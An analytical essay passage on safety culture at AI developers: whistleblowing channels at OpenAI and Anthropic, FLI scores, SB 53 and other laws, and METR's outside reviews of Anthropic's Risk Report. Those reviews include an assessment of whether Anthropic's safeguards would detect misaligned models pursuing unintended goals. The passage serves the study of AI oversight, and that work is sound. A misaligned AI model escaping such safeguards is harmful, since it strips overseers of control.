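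Amodei acknowledges part of the problem when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy overall, despite many mistakes. But whether the company does more good than harm depends heavily on how much more careful it is than its rivals, and its leaders are poorly placed to judge that impartially. The malaria team had the same difficulty estimating how much harm a delay would do.

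Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a kind of stopping rule, but Amodei, unlike Evidence Action, names no result that would trigger it, and the people it binds would decide when it applied. So far, both readings fit what Anthropic has done. If it published in advance what evidence would make it stop, people could use its later decisions to help judge which reading is right.

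### Money, competition, secrecy and growth

The people involved in these cases describe their own motives and seem sincere, but nobody has measured their conviction, compared more and less committed employees, or looked at how a similar company without a mission handled a similar dispute. Factors other than conviction may explain much of what happened.

Money is an obvious explanation. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Accepting a ban on more capable models two months earlier would have put the offering at risk, whatever the company's leaders believed about humanity. Tangermann warns that shareholders will now add to the pressure. Owning shares can also discourage employees from criticizing their company. But money is a poor explanation for Coxon's decision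 to give up his shares, and it doesn't explain why Hubinger volunteered that his employer had no plan.

Competition could keep a company building even if nobody there cared about its mission. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone, and Coxon also blamed the race. But competition and conviction are hard to separate here. A purely commercial company would fear losing customers to a rival, while a company that considers itself the responsible one can also see the rival's lead as a threat to humanity, which is a stronger reason to keep going. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

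The need for secrecy may be enough to explain the OpenAI dismissals. Any company with valuable secrets restricts what employees share, and an AI developer also has to worry about attackers and foreign governments. Yet these restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and for anyone but OpenAI to judge whether it enforced the rules fairly.

Rapid growth is probably an important factor in the disputes over safety at Anthropic. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with it told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Some former allies have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters,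 including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center", and that it has tried to make companies compete on safety.

Five people are a small sample of such a large company, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. If they are right, though, the problem they describe is closer to a lack of conviction than an excess of it. As a company grows, more people join for an interesting job or valuable shares, and fewer because they fear AI. These newcomers may be better at questioning beliefs that the founders share, but they may also have less reason to risk their jobs when they find something wrong.

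## Reporting channels, legal protection and outside review at AI developers

An employee of an AI company risks less by reporting a problem if the company has promised not to punish her and the law backs that promise. Leading developers now have formal reporting channels, and a few let outsiders review their safety claims.

Reporting channels mainly help with the third step, telling others. Suppose employees use a channel to report every problem they recognize, but the recipients take only half of the reports seriously. If the other three steps each succeed 90% of the time, the company fixes about 36% of its errors, compared with 59% for the earlier example group.

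### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of OpenAI's AI policies, from AI safety concerns, which it defines as any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Employees can therefore raise a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule. They need only a reasonable belief, and OpenAI promises to protect them even if they are wrong.

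OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. If a report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and works out whether anyone broke a rule. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which discusses it with experts. The team may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the issue, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it, but Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

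Treating safety concerns differently makes some sense, because they are often disagreements about judgment, with no rule to check the decision against. But Compliance mainly checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. That check might have helped the engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing. It would help less in a group that has all the information it needs but gives bad news too little weight.

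Under the policy, employees who disagree with a decision should also consider whether colleagues made it "with good intent", with sound reasoning and after meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. A sincere group always has good intent, and its members will usually think their reasoning is sound.

Employees may report to any government authority without telling OpenAI first. An outside evaluator such as METR is not a government authority, and the policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct. OpenAI's accusations against the three researchers it dismissed would fall under categories like these. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the policy that employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, partly because its technology matters for national security.

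The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns, describes the December 2025 version of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Employees and board members can report anonymously, and outside research partners apparently can too.

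At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or, if they concern him, to the president, Daniela Amodei. Both are founders of the company, so a report that its safety plan is failing goes to someone who has spent years on that plan.

It's less clear whether Anthropic protects employees who raise a concern when no rule has been broken. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic answered that its policy covers credible safety concerns even if no specific policy has been violated. But the document AIWI describes is about breaches, so an employee who read only that document might reasonably hesitate to report such a concern.

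### How other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The table compares the July 2026 results with those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Developer | Overall, 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation process, July 2026 | AI safety provisions, July 2026 |
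|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences among the top three scores mean little. FLI gave OpenAI 0 for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes this. Changing that 0 to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. FLI also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, but OpenAI's deadlines for these apply only to reports of misconduct. Low scores can also be misleading, because FLI gives 0 whenever it has no information.

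All nine developers scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking retaliation and the outcomes of reports. Written policies are poor evidence that a system works. Meta's score more than doubled, but FLI notes that Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach.

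AIWI rates companies only on what they make public. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published its partial one 14 months later. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies, according to FLI.

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses eight of them, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. The policy still offers no appeal, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives or whether an employee could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. AIWI also found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, an item on which FLI gave OpenAI a score of 10.

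There is little evidence about whether employees know about or trust these channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, but gives no sample size. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who talk to a whistleblowing group may be more worried than their colleagues.

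AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six AI companies and plans to publish a report. FLI suggests a standard under which at least 70% of a company's staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could use a short anonymous questionnaire to check whether it meets that standard.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives some of these promises legal force. According to FLI's summary, developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response.

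SB 53 protects some warnings even if nobody has broken a rule, but its standard is high. An employee who thinks there is a 5% chance that a safety test misses something important may not know whether that counts as a "specific and substantial" danger. The law also doesn't cover all staff. AIWI describes covered employees as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks, though OpenAI seems to let anyone use its channel. OpenAI's policy does not promise the monthly updates, but AIWI points out that the company may provide them anyway.

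There is no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. It was still not law in January 2026, according to AIWI, and it will lapse unless passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support one such bill, SB 53.

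Existing American law can discourage people from reporting a problem inside the company first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, don't protect someone who reports only internally and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI cites figures that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These figures describe different groups, so they can't be used to calculate how much reporting internally first raises the risk of retaliation. Some of the gap may also exist because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

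A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Transformer reports that the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies in November 2025. Going public is riskier because, according to OpenAI's policy, EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

A bill proposed in Colorado went further than SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the bill would protect AI workers who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a substantial risk to public safety, even if the developer has broken no law.

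### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An employee has to notice a problem and believe it matters before she can report it, so reporting channels do little for these first two steps. Outside reviewers can help with both. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August.

The first section concerns misalignment, which here means models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards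 and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A company should care whether the reasoning behind a correct risk estimate was sound, because a reviewer can reach the same estimate for different reasons and then disagree sharply about the next model. In an invented example, a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. The company puts these chances at 20%, 5% and 20%, and the reviewer puts them at 1%, 40% and 50%, so both estimate the risk at 0.2%. If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe, the company's estimate rises to 1% and the reviewer's to 20%.

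The second section is about AI that speeds up AI research. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

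In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access for this review than for the one in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, studied internal data and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Given that uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2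 is trivial, but a reader of the public report could easily have thought the speedup was well below 2.

None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It recorded its doubts in the private report, and Amodei publicly warned about the acceleration in September. Anthropic's wording resembles the malaria team's accurate but misleading summary. Conviction may have contributed, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it financial and legal reasons to choose reassuring words.

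The reviews show that sincere concern about a danger doesn't guarantee a balanced report on it. Anthropic was founded on that concern, but METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the models were improving. METR could tell partly because it had seen the private version.

Anthropic changed its position on November 10, five days after METR published its findings, when it said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and the timing doesn't show that METR prompted the change. Evidence of METR's influence is clearer in an earlier round. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of the February report that took account of planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. That helps with the fifth step,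 though a report is much easier to change than a model.

### What redactions and access limit

For the October review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. Readers still don't know how many other reviews a company has blocked, so the published record can look better than it should. If 30% of reviews were damning and companies blocked half of those, only about 18% of published reviews (15 out of 85) would be damning.

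In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

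METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it and have to rely on METR's judgment. METR probably shares some of Anthropic's blind spots, since both recruit from the AI safety community. It also needs Anthropic's permission to return, which could tempt it to be lenient, though its October review was harsh.

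Other developers keep more control over what evaluators publish. Google DeepMind told FLI that it publishes its own summaries of outside tests and has the final say on what goes into them. OpenAI requires evaluators to get approval before they publish results from tests of unreleased models.

OpenAI has also promised to embed outside auditors in the company, and in October the dismissed researchers were still urging it to keep that promise. By mid-2026, OpenAI had begun a pilot in which METR would regularly assess the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, removed METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Even an evaluator with an employee's access needs people inside the company who will explain what the data mean.

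### What the evidence implies for design

The evidence on conviction suggests four changes to reporting channels, legal protection and outside review. Nobody has tested these changes at an AI developer, so all four are at least partly inferences from other settings.

**Independent recipients.** Safety concerns should go to someone who has the technical knowledge to understand them and whose own work they don't threaten. This recommendation is an inference, mostly from research on how people judge unwelcome evidence and from what happened at NASA. FLI scored OpenAI 3 out of 10 and Anthropic 5 out of 10 on whether reports go to an impartial recipient. OpenAI could let employees go straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic could send reports to someone other than a founder. However, a board member who owns shares or has backed the company's strategy for years may not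 be much more impartial than a founder.

The statistical case for setting a stopping condition before seeing the results is well established, but the idea that written conditions restrain a convinced group is an inference, drawn mainly from Evidence Action's case. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models come close to a danger limit, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. A condition would be more likely to last if it named a test and a result, and let someone outside the company decide whether the model had reached that result.

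**Required replies to dissent.** SB 53 requires updates on an investigation, but an update can be as short as "we're looking into it". A company could require whoever rejects a safety concern to write down why, and what evidence would change the decision. Suppose an engineer thinks a safety test is too easy. Her manager disagrees, but writes that he would delay the release if the model failed a harder test more than 5% of the time. She then knows which experiment to run and what result would delay the release. This recommendation is also inferred, since the experiments on disagreement involved students talking face to face who were not told to reply in writing.

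**Protection for concerns about conduct that breaks no rule.** A sincere group's worst mistakes may break no rule, or may be in the rules themselves, as in the MDMA trials' safety manual. The survey of US federal employees offers indirect support for protecting people who raise concerns about such mistakes, because employees who doubted that wrongdoing was serious or proven were less likely to report it. But that is a correlation, and nobody has compared companies with and without this protection.

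Better reporting channels and stronger legal protection would also lead to more false alarms. Suppose one report in 20 reveals a real problem, and an expert needs two weeks to review each report. Finding one real problem then takes 40 weeks of expert time on average. That is little time for a company with thousands of employees, and it is worth spending if even a few of those problems could be catastrophic.
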